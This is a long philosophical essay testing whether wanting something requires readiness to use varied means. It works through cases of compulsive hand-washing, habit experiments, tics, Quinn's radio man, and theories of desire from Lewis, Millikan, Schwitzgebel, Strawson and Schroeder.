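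To refute the flexibility requirement, an addiction would have to make someone rigid about the seeking too. Suppose the heroin user goes to the same corner every night, finds nobody there, and goes home sick and miserable with another dealer's number in her pocket. She isn't trying to quit, she has the money, and she isn't afraid of the dealer. Her desire for heroin never leads her to call, even when she thinks of it. If people like her exist, they are very different from the resourceful drug users whom Singer and colleagues set out to model.

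## Compulsive rituals and urges to perform one act

The heroin user who stands at an empty corner could get what she wants from another dealer, but someone with a compulsive ritual may want something she can get only by performing it. For example, a woman might wash her hands in a fixed order whenever she has touched a door handle. She washes the left palm, the right palm and then each finger from thumb to little finger, and repeats the sequence until she has done it three times. If anybody interrupts her, she starts again. A nurse offers her a hand rub that kills more germs than soap. She believes that it does, but she still washes her hands at the sink.

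She may have obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have obsessions, which are intrusive and distressing thoughts, or compulsions, which are acts they feel driven to repeat, or both. *The Seeking Proxies for Internal States (SPIS) Model of OCD* quotes the standard American diagnostic manual's definition, in which people perform compulsions in response to an obsession or under rules they must apply rigidly, and do so to reduce distress or prevent something they dread.

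### What the washing is for

The woman might want clean hands, relief from distress, or the sequence itself. The nurse could learn a lot about which she wants by offering her the hand rub one day and a pill that takes the distress away on another.

| What she wants | Would the hand rub give it to her? | Would the pill? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean hands | Yes | No |
| Relief from distress | Only if it calms her | Yes |
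| The washing sequence | No | No |

If a compulsive hand-washer wants clean hands, she knows an easier way to get them and won't use it, so she looks like a counterexample to the flexibility requirement. If she wants relief, she meets the requirement as long as she would take a pill that provided it. If she wants to perform the washing sequence itself, no other way of washing would do, because it would be a different act.

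Some evidence suggests that people with OCD want more from their rituals than clean hands or a locked door. In *Manifestation of Incompleteness in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder (OCD)*, 75 per cent of patients' rituals continued after the patients had finished the task they said they were doing. Most of the extra acts did not contribute to that task. People without OCD also continued after finishing a task, but not for as long.

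But someone may carry on because she can't tell that she has finished. According to the SPIS model, goals such as cleanliness and safety have no clear end point, so most people stop when they feel they have done enough. A person who has trouble detecting that feeling may rely on a fixed rule, such as washing three times. *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* uses a computer model to offer a different explanation. The simulated agents that washed compulsively held the same beliefs as the others, except that they underestimated how well washing prevents illness.

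On either account, the woman could refuse the hand rub and still be flexible, because she wants to be *sure* that her hands are clean. The nurse could offer her a paper strip that turns green on clean skin. If she trusted the strip and stopped washing at the sink, she would have changed her means. If she trusted it, saw it turn green and washed anyway, we would have to look for another desire to explain the washing.

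Many people probably perform compulsive rituals because they want relief. *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* includes an account by a man called John. He checks five times that the gas fire is off before he leaves home. If it doesn't feel right, he repeats the whole routine, and eventually he asks his partner to check. His partner's check is a second means, which suggests that John wants to be safe, or to stop worrying, more than he wants to do the checking himself.

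Other patients insist that only the act will do. One of the 18 people interviewed for *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* compared a compulsion to the need for air when somebody pushes your head under water. But a person under water would also accept a snorkel. She has to surface only because she has no other way to get air, and a patient may similarly have to wash only because nothing else has ever brought relief.

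Most compulsions don't fit into just one row of the table. *Biomarkers of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Subtypes* reports that about 85 per cent of them have several motives, which can include avoiding harm and ending a feeling that things are "not just right". So the woman may want both clean hands and the sequence. Her refusal of the hand rub would then tell us little about how flexible she is about getting clean, because the rub would give her only clean hands. We would learn more if the water were off. If she used the rub and was still upset about missing the sequence, that would show that she wanted both and was flexible about how she got clean.

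### When the act is the end

Now suppose she wants only the sequence. Washing in this order is the sequence, not a means to it, so she seems to have no means that she could vary, even in principle. If she nevertheless wants the sequence, wanting can't require a readiness to use different means.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between wanting a means to an end and wanting an instance of it. Someone who wants to be civil may keep himself from yelling at a drunk in the street. The encyclopedia calls his desire to keep quiet a "realizer" desire, because keeping quiet is an instance of civility. He could also be civil in other ways, such as by wishing the drunk good night, but the woman's end is so specific that only one kind of act is an instance of it.

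People often want to perform an act for its own sake. A man who wants to climb the north face of a mountain will turn down a helicopter ride to the top, and a woman who wants to play a certain sonata won't be satisfied with a recording. If the argument holds for the ritual, it also holds for these desires.

But someone who wants to perform one particular act can still vary the means of getting to perform it. If the climber's train to the mountain is cancelled, he takes a bus, and if the pianist's piano is out of tune, she borrows a friend's. The woman with the ritual may be just as resourceful. When the bathroom tap runs dry, she goes to the kitchen, and when her husband stands in the doorway, she argues with him or waits until he is asleep. James's Romeo can likewise reach Juliet in many ways, even though there is only one way to kiss her.

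The flexibility requirement can therefore be kept if it covers the steps that lead up to an act as well as the act itself. That seems a fair reading, because the requirement doesn't imply that the last step has to vary.

Some acts need hardly any preparation, though. In *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, Gillan and Robbins (2014) mention patients who seemed to have obsessions but no compulsions, until Williams and colleagues found that they had mental compulsions and compulsions to seek reassurance. A man who has to count silently to seven needs no equipment, but he can still protect the act, for example by leaving a noisy room or putting off a phone call until he has finished. If he would do none of this, and counts only when nothing distracts him, it is much less clear that he wants to count, because the numbers may just run through his head like a tune.

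Preparatory steps also help us interpret the behavior of the commuter who waits at the closed bridge. We can test the claim that he wants to get to work *over the bridge*, although it is too easy to make. If he wanted to cross the bridge for its own sake, he would look for another way onto it when a truck blocked his usual ramp, and he might drive over it on a Sunday when he had nowhere to go.

The woman would be a counterexample if she stood crying at the dry bathroom tap, knew that the kitchen tap worked, and couldn't bring herself to use it. Someone might reply that she wants to perform the sequence *at this sink*. In that case we would expect her to at least try to get this sink working, by looking for the valve or calling a plumber.

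### Shocks that could no longer come

All of this assumes that she washes because she wants something. Gillan and Robbins doubt that this is generally true of compulsions, and argue that those in OCD may be habits in the technical sense.

Claire Gillan and her colleagues tested this in *Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2014). Twenty-five people with OCD and 25 without it did the same foot-pedal and shock task that de Wit and colleagues gave to students. De Wit and colleagues report that after three trials with each warning signal, the two groups were equally good at holding back when a response was unnecessary. Both groups then practiced for another 30 trials per signal, after which the experimenters devalued one response by removing the electrodes from one wrist. The people with OCD kept responding to that wrist's signal more often than the others did, although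 the groups responded about equally to the signal for the wrist that was still connected. In a follow-up study with 40 trials per signal, people with OCD again did worse after the devaluation.

Fear doesn't easily explain the difference. The groups did not differ in how much their hands sweated, which is a sign of arousal, or in how likely they thought a shock was. When the experimenters asked patients why they had kept responding, many used the word "habit" or something similar. Some said they thought they could still get a shock, although the patients had rated this very unlikely moments earlier.

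The patients with OCD pressed the pedal more than the people without OCD, though both groups thought a shock equally unlikely. Pressing takes almost no effort, so a patient might sensibly have pressed just in case, as people check for a passport they know is in their bag. But this would explain the difference between the groups only if the patients minded a tiny risk more.

The patients also felt an urge to make the unnecessary responses, even though they knew that the electrodes were off. The nurse who drove to her old hospital, by contrast, felt no urge to go there and turned back when she noticed. Gillan and Robbins suggest that such urges may result from habit. They quote George Eliot's *Silas Marner* on a movement that someone repeats "until the repetition has bred a want, which is incipient habit".

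If that is right, a compulsion can begin as a habit and later express a desire to perform the act. An experimenter could look for this desire by moving the useless pedal out of easy reach. A patient who stretched for it or moved her chair would be taking steps toward pressing it. If she pressed the pedal only when it was already under her foot, we would have less reason to say she wanted to press it.

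### Whether habit or anxiety comes first

*Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder*, a 2026 review, describes the older cognitive-behavioral account, in which an obsession makes a person anxious and she performs the compulsion to feel better. Gillan and Robbins propose that the compulsion often comes first. For example, a woman notices that she feels compelled to clean and concludes that she must be afraid of contamination. They compare this to a well-known experiment in which people did a very boring task, told newcomers that it was enjoyable, and afterward rated it more favorably. A mistaken fear can last for years, because someone who always washes never finds out what would happen if she didn't.

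Gillan and Robbins also argue that the older account can't explain why a patient flicks a light switch to prevent a traffic accident when she knows the two are unconnected. This objection is much weaker if she is trying to stop feeling dreadful rather than to prevent the accident, since flicking the switch may bring relief whatever she believes about traffic.

*Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity* (Teckentrup, Fox and colleagues, 2026) followed 179 people in daily life. Of these, 63 tracked a behavior typical of OCD (such as checking or cleaning), 52 tracked binge eating, and 64 tracked compulsive phone-checking. Three times a day for six weeks, an app prompted them to answer questions about the previous two hours.

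| Experience in the same two hours | Strength of its link with time spent on the compulsion |
|---|---|
| Urge to start the compulsion | 0.61 |
| Repetitive, distressing thoughts | 0.21 |
| Anxiety | 0.15 |

Urges also predicted slightly more compulsive behavior five hours later, as did attempts to resist the behavior, but distressing thoughts and anxiety did not. Teckentrup and colleagues take the importance of urges as support for a habit-like mechanism.

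That conclusion goes further than the data. An "urge to start" washing is close to what most people would call wanting to wash, and people would be expected to wash more when they want to. We can't tell from this link whether the urge came from a habit or from a hope of relief. Teckentrup and colleagues mention an earlier study in which patients' urges rose before a mental compulsion and fell within about a minute of performing it. Questions asked five hours apart would miss that change. Only 56 of the 179 people had a diagnosis. The results also give some reason to doubt the theory that compulsions produce obsessions, because time spent on compulsions did not predict more distressing thoughts later in the day, though the process might take months or years.

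Anxiety has a larger role in *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion*, by Sallie, Casero and colleagues (2025). They had 443 adults press keys to avoid hearing a scream or the scrape of metal on slate, and then turned one of the sounds down to 15 per cent of its volume. People who kept responding to the signal for the quiet sound reported stronger urges to respond. They also tended to report more compulsive behavior in everyday life, such as gambling, binge eating and obsessive-compulsive symptoms, but anxiety and depression fully accounted for this link.

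Sallie and colleagues think habitual avoidance makes people more anxious and depressed, which leads to compulsions. But the same pattern could arise if anxious people are slower to stop avoiding things. Even a quiet scream may be worth avoiding, so some people who kept avoiding it may have been pursuing a goal rather than following a habit. Geana, Boisseau and colleagues (2026) point out in *OCD Compulsions as Aberrant Integration of Uncertainty* that most anxious people never develop compulsions, so anxiety can't be the whole explanation. They propose an account based on uncertainty.

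Neither side of this dispute has produced a counterexample to the flexibility requirement. If anxiety drives the washing, the woman wants relief, and we can ask whether she would accept it in another form. If habit drives it without any want, her washing is no more relevant to the requirement than the nurse's wrong turn. If habit has given her a desire for the washing itself, we need to know what she would do if the tap were dry, which none of these studies investigated.

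### Tics and stuttering

Stuttering is the standard example of a disposition to behave in a certain way that is not a desire. Tics are harder to classify. A tic is a sudden, repeated movement or sound, such as a shrug or a sniff. People with Tourette syndrome have several movement tics and at least one vocal tic. According to *Tourette Syndrome and Consciousness of Action* (2013), the vast majority of them feel uncomfortable bodily sensations, called premonitory urges, along with their tics.

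A man who shrugs fifty times a day and a woman who stutters fifty times a day both have a strong disposition to do one particular thing. Yet it sounds more natural to say that he wants to shrug, at least in the moment before he does it, than that she wants to stutter.

The felt urge is the obvious difference, but people can feel that they are about to do something without wanting to do it. They often feel a sneeze coming, for example, without wanting to sneeze. When a sneeze gets stuck, though, some people look at a bright light to bring it on, and taking this step clearly shows that they want to sneeze.

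Something similar may be true of tics. Many people can hold a tic back for a while. A boy who holds back a shrug during an exam may go out to the corridor to let it go, and if the corridor is full of people, he may look for an empty classroom. The woman who stutters may swap a difficult word for an easier one to avoid stuttering. So although the shrug and the stutter are equally fixed, only the boy takes varied steps to perform the act.

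The boy may want relief from the sensation, not the tic itself. In habit reversal therapy, which Gillan and Robbins mention as a possible treatment for compulsive habits, people learn to make a different movement when they feel the urge coming. If the other movement relieved the sensation and the boy was content, the tic was only one of his means of getting relief.

A harder case is a man who feels an urge to shrug, gets relief only from shrugging, and would never take any step to make shrugging easier. One could say that he wants to shrug because the shrug relieves him, whereas stuttering only gets in the way of the word a person is trying to say. One could instead define a desire as a state whose *function* is to produce a certain action. The encyclopedia attributes such theories to Ruth Millikan and David Papineau. Presumably nothing in the woman who stutters has the function of making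 her stutter, so this definition implies that she doesn't want to stutter, without requiring that desires allow varied means. But it is no easier to show that anything in the man has the function of making him shrug. He would probably say "I have to" rather than "I want to", and it isn't obvious that he would be wrong.

### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn (1993) described a man who turns on every radio he sees, but not to hear music or the news, and who gets no pleasure from it. Quinn argued that a bare disposition like this gives the man no reason to turn radios on. Whether he *wants* to turn them on is a separate question, and the answer seems to depend on how much he would do to turn one on.

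Perhaps he only turns the knob of any radio within reach, even if it's unplugged, and then walks on. His behavior is much like a tic, and we don't need a desire to explain it. But perhaps he climbs over a sofa to reach one radio, plugs it in, and goes out to buy batteries for another. When he hears of a third radio in a neighbor's shed, he makes up a story to borrow the key. It would be very hard to explain why he bought the batteries and made up the story without saying that he wanted something.

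We could also find out whether he wants radios to be *on* or wants *to turn them on* himself. If he only wants them on, he should be content when his wife gets to one first. But if he wants to turn them on, he might wait until she has left the room, switch it off, and switch it on again. His desire would then be for the act, like the washing woman's, and he would be flexible only in how he gets to the knob.

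Philosophers who tie desire to pleasure, or to something's seeming good, will deny that even the resourceful radio man has a desire, because he sees nothing attractive in turning on radios. It seems better to say that he wants to turn them on and that this makes no sense to anyone, including him. Both views are compatible with the flexibility requirement, which allows for flexibility without desire.

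The case that would threaten the action-based theory is nearly the reverse of Quinn's. A man loves turning on radios and is delighted by the thought of doing it. He finds a radio unplugged and knows what the plug is for, but he stands looking at it sadly and doesn't plug it in. He isn't lazy or shy, and there is nothing he would rather be doing. A pleasure-based theory implies that he wants to turn the radio on, while the action-based theory implies that he doesn't. Most people who met him would probably assume that he wanted to and ask what was stopping him, as they would with the woman crying at the dry tap.

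## Strict condition, matter of degree, or sign with exceptions

If the man who looks sadly at the unplugged radio really wants to turn it on, the flexibility requirement is false as it stands. A defender of the requirement can deny that he wants to. Other philosophers would say that he wants to only to some degree, or that he is an exception to something true of most people. These views differ most over agents whose rigidity is hard to explain away:

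- an animal whose nervous system can produce only one routine for getting food
- the commuter who sits at the closed bridge every morning, alert and upset about being late, and can't bring himself to take the tunnel
- the woman with the washing ritual who stands crying at the dry bathroom tap, although she knows that the kitchen tap works

### No varied means, no desire

On the strict view, no creature wants an end unless it is ready to pursue that end by different means. A defender of this view has to explain the three cases as something other than desire, and will probably call the animal's routine a reflex and the two people's attitudes wishes.

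The reflex description is fairly easy to defend, even if the animal performs its routine more vigorously when it is hungry. The state of the body affects some reflexes, although a knee jerk doesn't depend on hunger. For example, people startle more at a loud bang when they are already frightened, and they don't startle in order to get anything.

The commuter is a bigger problem for the strict view. Closing the bridge changes nothing about him, so if he isn't ready to take the tunnel today, he wasn't ready to take it last month, when the bridge was open. The strict view seems to imply that he never wanted to get to the office, even though he set an alarm and drove there for years.

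The best reply is that the commuter was flexible in other ways. If his car had broken down, he would have taken the bus, which uses the same bridge, and if the buses had been on strike, he would have cycled. This seems right, but it leaves open how much flexibility desire requires. If one alternative is enough, then the commuter wants to get to work even while he sits at the barrier, and the woman at the dry tap wants to wash, as long as she would argue with a husband who stood in her way.

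The version of the action-based theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is much stricter, since it requires a disposition to take *whatever* actions the person believes will work. Suppose a father would try eleven ways of reaching his injured daughter but can't make himself try a twelfth, though he has no competing desire and nothing is masking his disposition. This version implies that he doesn't want to reach her, which is very hard to believe.

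A defender could still call the father's attitude a wish, but that helps only if wishes differ from desires in something besides flexibility. They may differ in their effect on attention. People who want a new apartment start noticing "for rent" signs, and a psychologist could check whether people who are rigid about an end notice fewer opportunities to reach it. If they noticed just as many, "wish" would be only another name for a desire without flexibility.

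### A suitable proportion of cases

The father's case may suggest that flexibility, and perhaps desire with it, comes in degrees. On the graded view, a creature wants an end more fully the more ready it is to pursue that end by different means.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's theory of dispositions offers a way to make this precise. As Vetter explains in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (2011), they hold that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of that stimulus. Nobody would call a sturdy concrete block fragile just because it might break if it landed on one weak corner at exactly the right angle. A crystal glass can be fragile even if it might survive a fall at one lucky angle. One glass can be more fragile than another because it would break in a larger proportion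 of cases. The conversational context determines how large a proportion is suitable.

For the dogs in the yard with three gates, the stimulus is a morning when at least one gate is open, and the response is going through an open gate to the food. The table also includes a dog that uses gate A or B but never C.

| Which mornings we count | Flexible dog | Dog that uses A or B | Dog that only uses A |
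|---|---|---|---|
| All seven solvable settings | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Settings with exactly one gate open | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Settings with A shut and another gate open | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In an early version of their account, Manley and Wasserman required a response in *most* cases. With three gates, gate A is open in four of the seven solvable settings, so by that standard the dog that only uses A is disposed to get to its food. Adding gates doesn't change this. With ten, A is open in 512 of the 1,023 solvable settings, which is still just over half. But if the owner opens only one gate each morning, the same dog succeeds a third of the time with three gates and a tenth with ten.

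The result therefore depends heavily on which cases we count. The bottom row is the most relevant to the flexibility requirement, because a dog that prefers A can show it is ready to use another gate only when A is shut. But Manley and Wasserman's formula doesn't require us to use that row or set the proportion of successes needed for wanting. The dog that uses A or B succeeds in two thirds of the relevant cases, which could count as plenty of flexibility or as a serious lack of it.

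Vetter raises a different problem, about chance. Suppose that on any morning, whichever gates are open, there is a 1 per cent chance that a squirrel distracts the flexible dog and it misses its meal. Then in every setting we can say only that the dog very probably would eat, not that it *would*, so its score falls from 7 of 7 to zero. Vetter proposes counting complete possible courses of events instead of general types of situation. The dog eats in about 99 per cent of those, so its score is about 0.99. Manley and Wasserman suggest replacing "would" with "would probably", but Vetter points out that they would then need one threshold for the probability and another for the proportion. Any graded account of desire needs a fix like one of these, because no animal is perfectly reliable.

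### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea offer formulas that we can apply to the paths animals actually take. They measure persistence by how much more often than chance a creature moves toward its goal:

persistence = (share of moves toward the goal − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

Lee and McShea measured persistence in *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily toward one end. About 52 per cent of the bacteria's moves took them toward the higher concentration, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, so their persistence was (0.52 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.04. They also asked a person to find a hidden heat source under a metal plate by moving one finger along a grid. When the finger was between one and two grid units from the source, 65 per cent of its moves brought it closer, compared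 with 38 per cent expected by chance, which gives a persistence of (0.65 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38) = 0.44.

For plasticity, they measure how much longer the path becomes as the starting point gets farther from the goal:

plasticity = 1 / (extra length of path for each extra unit of starting distance)

A creature that always takes the shortest path has a plasticity of 1. In one calculation, the bacteria's paths grew by about 1.4 units for each extra unit of distance, so their plasticity was 0.71. The person's path grew by 5.7 steps, for a plasticity of 0.18. The person was more persistent than the bacteria but less plastic. Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. They don't conclude anything about bacteria and people in general, because the two tasks were so different.

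Neither formula measures a creature's readiness to change means. If the dog that only uses A runs straight to its food whenever A is open, it scores 1 on both. When A is shut, it never reaches the food. Lee and McShea calculated plasticity only from journeys that reached the goal, so their calculation would exclude those mornings. They also set no minimum score for goal-directedness, and they warn that their formulas would be hard to apply to human desires.

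### Whether desire comes in degrees too

Even a perfect measure of flexibility wouldn't show that desire itself comes in degrees, because more flexibility might only be better evidence that a desire is present. Similarly, more footprints in the snow outside a house are better evidence that somebody has visited, even though a visit either happened or didn't.

Desires vary in strength, but strength is separate from flexibility. If the owner teaches the dog that only uses A to go through B as well, the dog becomes more flexible without wanting its food any more. A defender of the graded view can answer that the dog's desire has become a clearer case of desire without becoming stronger, just as adding a low back to a stool makes it more like a chair without making it bigger.

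The encyclopedia raises another difficulty with the example of someone who wants a child called Cecilia to do well. He is less disposed to help her when he is sleepy or in a low mood, but he doesn't seem to care less about her then. If wanting were just a disposition to act, his desire for her welfare would weaken whenever he got sleepy. The proportion account handles this fairly well, because the possible cases it counts already include those in which he is sleepy, so the proportion doesn't change when one of them occurs.

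Some philosophers treat agency, rather than desire, as a matter of degree. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, compares AI systems along five dimensions: pursuing goals, acting without prompting, affecting the world directly, planning ahead, and acting for reasons. One system can score higher than another on some dimensions and lower on others, so it doesn't always make sense to ask which is more of an agent. Dung applies the same dimensions to people. A patient with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, scores high on everything except affecting the world directly. In Dung's view, habitual behavior still shows preferences, but it is less goal-directed than behavior based on the value of its outcome.

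This seems to describe the patient better than saying that she wants help less fully than a healthy person does. But Dung's minimal sense of having goals requires only that talk of goals helps us predict or understand what a system does, and even bacteria have goals in this sense. Someone who thinks desire requires more than this could accept Dung's account of agency and still hold the strict view of desire.

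### Lewis on madmen and calculators

Some views closely connect flexibility with desire but allow individual exceptions. The simplest treats the use of varied means as a defeasible sign of desire, meaning evidence that other evidence can outweigh. The commuter's failure to take the tunnel is then evidence against his wanting to get to work, while his distress and his years of driving there are evidence for it. This view leaves open what desire is, and David Lewis offered an answer that allows exceptions.

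In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis imagined a man whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and who has no inclination to stop the pain. Lewis argued that this man could still be in pain, because he is in the state that makes *most* people groan and try to get away. In "Postscripts to 'Radical Interpretation'" (1983), he extended the idea to belief and desire. A man called Karl might want fame even though nothing in his own behavior would suggest it.

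Lewis draws a comparison with a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In calculators of this model, a certain electrical state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. A defective calculator might be in that state without the usual effects. Lewis thinks we would still rightly say that it has the number in register 17, because that state stores the number in calculators of its kind.

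On this view, to want something is to be in the state that typically leads members of one's kind to pursue it in varied ways. The commuter may be in the same state as many other drivers who want to get to work and would turn toward the tunnel. If so, he also wants to get to work, but something is wrong with how his desire operates.

Lewis's view is less helpful for the animal that has only one routine. If an injury has made this animal rigid while others of its species are flexible, it may still want its food. But if the whole species is rigid, flexible pursuit isn't the typical role of any state these animals have, so no member is an exception. An injured animal and a healthy member of a rigid species could therefore behave in exactly the same way, and only the injured one would want its food.

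The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel described an even stranger consequence of Lewis's theory in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011). Suppose a man is in a state that works like pain in most people but like hunger in him and a few others. The theory implies that he is in pain. If everyone but him and those few others died, he would no longer be an exception, and his pain could turn into hunger without any change inside him.

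Lewis admits that whether a state is a particular desire depends partly on other members of the kind. But he also counts some of the ways those members might have been. This weakens the genocide objection, since killing people doesn't change how they might have lived. It is unclear which possible lives should count, and whether the man's kind is humanity or the few people built like him. Lewis accepts that in hard cases there may be no fact about what someone wants.

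Edward Elliott argues in *Of Mice and Madmen* that the problem is much worse than a few hard cases. He concludes that if mental states depend mainly on what is typical, we can interpret any individual as having any consistent set of beliefs and desires. Suppose we reinterpret one dog's desire for food as a desire for water. Nearly every dog still fits the usual pattern, so what is typical of dogs hasn't changed. Lewis has a partial answer, because he wants to identify attitudes with physical states. If this dog's brain is in the state that counts as wanting food in other dogs, we can't reinterpret that state for this dog alone. But this answer works only if dogs' brains are similar enough to share such states, and Lewis concedes that human brains might not be.

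### Desires as states with a job to do

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau define a desire as a mental state with the function of producing certain actions. Their definition allows exceptions in a different way, because a thing can have a function without performing it. A smoke alarm with a flat battery still has the function of warning people about smoke, and the commuter's state can have the function of getting him to work even while he sits at the barrier. An animal with only one routine can also want its food if one of its mental states has the function of getting it fed, whether or not the rest of its species is flexible.

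But many things in the body have functions and involve no desire. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) describes goal-directed activity by the standards it can meet or miss, such as happening at the right time and only when an animal needs it. One example is blood clotting. When a blood vessel tears, it exposes collagen, a protein that starts the clotting. A clot that forms in a healthy artery is a mistake because it blocks blood flow, but it would be absurd to say that blood wants to clot. Hill and colleagues deliberately describe such activity without assuming beliefs or desires.

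Millikan and Papineau can reply that their theory covers only *mental* states. They then have to explain why the animal's feeding state is mental and the state of its blood isn't. One natural answer is that a mental state combines with whatever the animal believes about how to get food. But a state that did this would normally lead the animal to try different means as its beliefs changed, so flexibility would be part of what makes the state mental after all.

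### A close enough match

In *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024), Schwitzgebel holds that to want something is to match, closely enough and other things being equal, a certain profile of dispositions to act, feel and think. His own theory doesn't depend on other people or on functions. If he wants his daughter to do well in school, he is disposed to encourage her, to leave her alone while she does her homework, to feel pleased when she succeeds and to reject plans that would have her drop out. He won't encourage her homework while the house is on fire, but that doesn't count against the desire. He compares wanting to being an extravert. An extravert may dislike one kind of party, and extraverts need not all share any single disposition. Schwitzgebel defended this approach for attitudes in general in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012).

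Some people match only part of the profile. A dieter reaches for a piece of chocolate cake, then looks away and tells himself sincerely that he doesn't want to eat it. Schwitzgebel thinks we can say that he is in between wanting the cake and not wanting it, so that neither description is quite right. Most philosophers would say instead that he has two conflicting desires. The woman at the dry tap may also be in between, because she cries and thinks constantly about washing but doesn't do the obvious thing that would let her wash. Schwitzgebel calls a feeling that occurs without the other dispositions a "wraith" of a desire.

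Schwitzgebel's theory allows fewer exceptions than Lewis's. Lewis thinks a mental state can fail entirely to play its usual role in an exceptional person. For Schwitzgebel, someone who doesn't match the profile closely enough doesn't have the desire, whatever state their brain is in.

One can object that "closely enough" is vague and that Schwitzgebel doesn't say how much each disposition counts. His theory would be close to the graded view if action counted for most of the profile, and close to a pleasure-based theory if feeling did. He can reply that ordinary words for personality are just as vague, and that people still use them to predict what their friends will do. This is a good defense of the vagueness, but it doesn't support any particular verdict on the woman at the tap.

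### Desire as something other than readiness to act

Flexibility might also be a common *effect* of desire rather than part of what desire is. Galen Strawson, who invented the Weather Watchers, ties desire to pleasure. In the encyclopedia's simple version of this theory, a creature wants something if and only if it is disposed to feel pleasure when that thing seems to have come about and displeasure when it seems not to have. The commuter is upset because he isn't at work and would be relieved to arrive, so on this theory he wants to get there, regardless of how many routes he would take.

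The usual objection is that this gets cause and effect the wrong way round. A football fan is delighted when her team wins *because* she wanted it to, so her desire can't simply be a tendency to be delighted. Another problem is that people can pursue something resourcefully without enjoying it, as some patients who crave L-Dopa may do. Strawson could say that they want it because they are miserable without it, but this wouldn't help with Quinn's man if he goes to great trouble to turn on radios and feels nothing either way.

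In *Pleasure and Desire*, Peter Carruthers splits desire into two components. One is an urge that leads directly to action unless the person suppresses it. The other is valence, or how good or bad something feels, which people combine with their beliefs about means when they decide what to do. The urge affects decisions only indirectly, because suppressing it takes effort and is unpleasant. This distinction fits the washing woman well. If she has only an urge to wash, we would expect her to be stuck when the tap is dry. If the thought of washing also has a strong positive valence, it is surprising that she doesn't go to the kitchen, and something must be interfering with her decision.

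Timothy Schroeder ties desire to learning instead. When a rat presses a lever and gets sugar, a signal in its brain strengthens the tendency to press. On his theory, to want sugar is to use a mental representation of sugar to drive this kind of learning. Varied means are a predictable result, because any movement that leads to sugar can become more likely. But an animal with one unchangeable feeding routine could still want food if getting it taught the animal something else, such as which places to visit.

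This theory implies that a creature could want sunny days without feeling good about them or being moved to bring them about, which the encyclopedia calls hard to swallow. Schroeder replies that scientists should discover what desire is, as they discovered that water is H2O. He thinks one dopamine-releasing system in the brain is the common cause of the actions, pleasures and some of the thoughts we associate with desire, and that desire is the learning this system drives. If he is right about the brain, we have a reason to accept some odd conclusions about imaginary creatures. But many people would sooner conclude that he had found only the usual cause of desire's effects in animals like us.

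### How the views divide on the hard cases

| View | Does the animal with one routine want food? | Does the commuter want to get to work? | Does the woman at the dry tap want to wash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | No | Yes if one alternative is enough, no if he must be ready to use every means he knows | Yes if one alternative is enough, otherwise no |
| Graded | Hardly at all | To a fair degree | To the degree that she would take other steps |
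| Defeasible sign | Probably not, unless there is strong evidence from elsewhere | Probably | Probably |
| Typical role (Lewis) | Only if most of its species are flexible | Yes, if he is in the state that makes others look for another road | Yes, if she is in the state that sends others to the kitchen |
| Function (Millikan, Papineau) | Yes, if a mental state of its has the function of getting it fed | Yes, if he has a state with the function of getting him to work | Only if she has a state with the function of making her wash |
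| Close match (Schwitzgebel) | Depends on how it feels and what it attends to | Probably | In between |
| Pleasure (Strawson) | Yes, if it enjoys getting food and minds going without | Yes | Yes, if washing would please her and she minds not doing it |
| Learning (Schroeder) | Yes, if getting food drives its learning | Yes, if arriving drives his | Yes, if finishing the sequence drives hers |

The views agree more about the commuter than about the animal. The commuter pursues other things flexibly and can describe his feelings, and many other people would take the tunnel. An animal from a rigid species has no flexible relatives to compare it with, so the evidence that it has a desire comes mostly from what it feels or how it learns, which are harder to observe.

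### Whether exceptions make the claim empty

The most serious objection to views that allow exceptions is that they rule nothing out. If a creature varies its means, the theorist says that it wants something, and if it doesn't, the theorist calls it an exception. Such a view would avoid every counterexample only because it told us nothing about any particular creature. The claim that a dog would go through gate B *unless something prevents it* has much the same problem.

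Lewis's best reply is that "such failures cannot be too common". His view rules out a species whose members all want food as we do but never look for a second way to get it. The claim therefore puts some limit on populations, though any particular individual could still be an exception. To show that the commuter is one, we would need evidence that he is in the same state as other drivers, and his behavior at the barrier can't provide it.

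Treating flexibility as a defeasible sign has clearer consequences for individuals. Suppose we start out thinking that a dog is equally likely to want its food or not, and that 90 per cent of dogs that want food try a second gate when the first is shut, while 20 per cent of dogs that don't want food wander through one anyway. If our dog doesn't try a second gate, the odds that it wants food fall from 1:1 to 10:80, or 1:8, which is a probability of about 11 per cent. But suppose it also whines and scratches at gate A, which 80 per cent of dogs that want food do and only 5 per cent of the others do. The odds then increase by a factor of 16, to 2:1. The dog probably wants its food, even though its failure to try another gate was strong evidence against that.

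The charge of emptiness would be fair against someone who never counted inflexibility as evidence against desire. If dogs that want food were just as likely to ignore the second gate as dogs that don't, the odds would stay at 1:1 whatever the dog did at the gates, and flexibility would not be a sign of desire. An experimenter could test this by using other signs of wanting, such as how hard a dog works at a familiar gate and whether it loses interest in the gate after eating. If dogs with all these signs ignored an open second gate as often as dogs with none, even after learning to use it, that would be strong evidence against the exception-allowing view.

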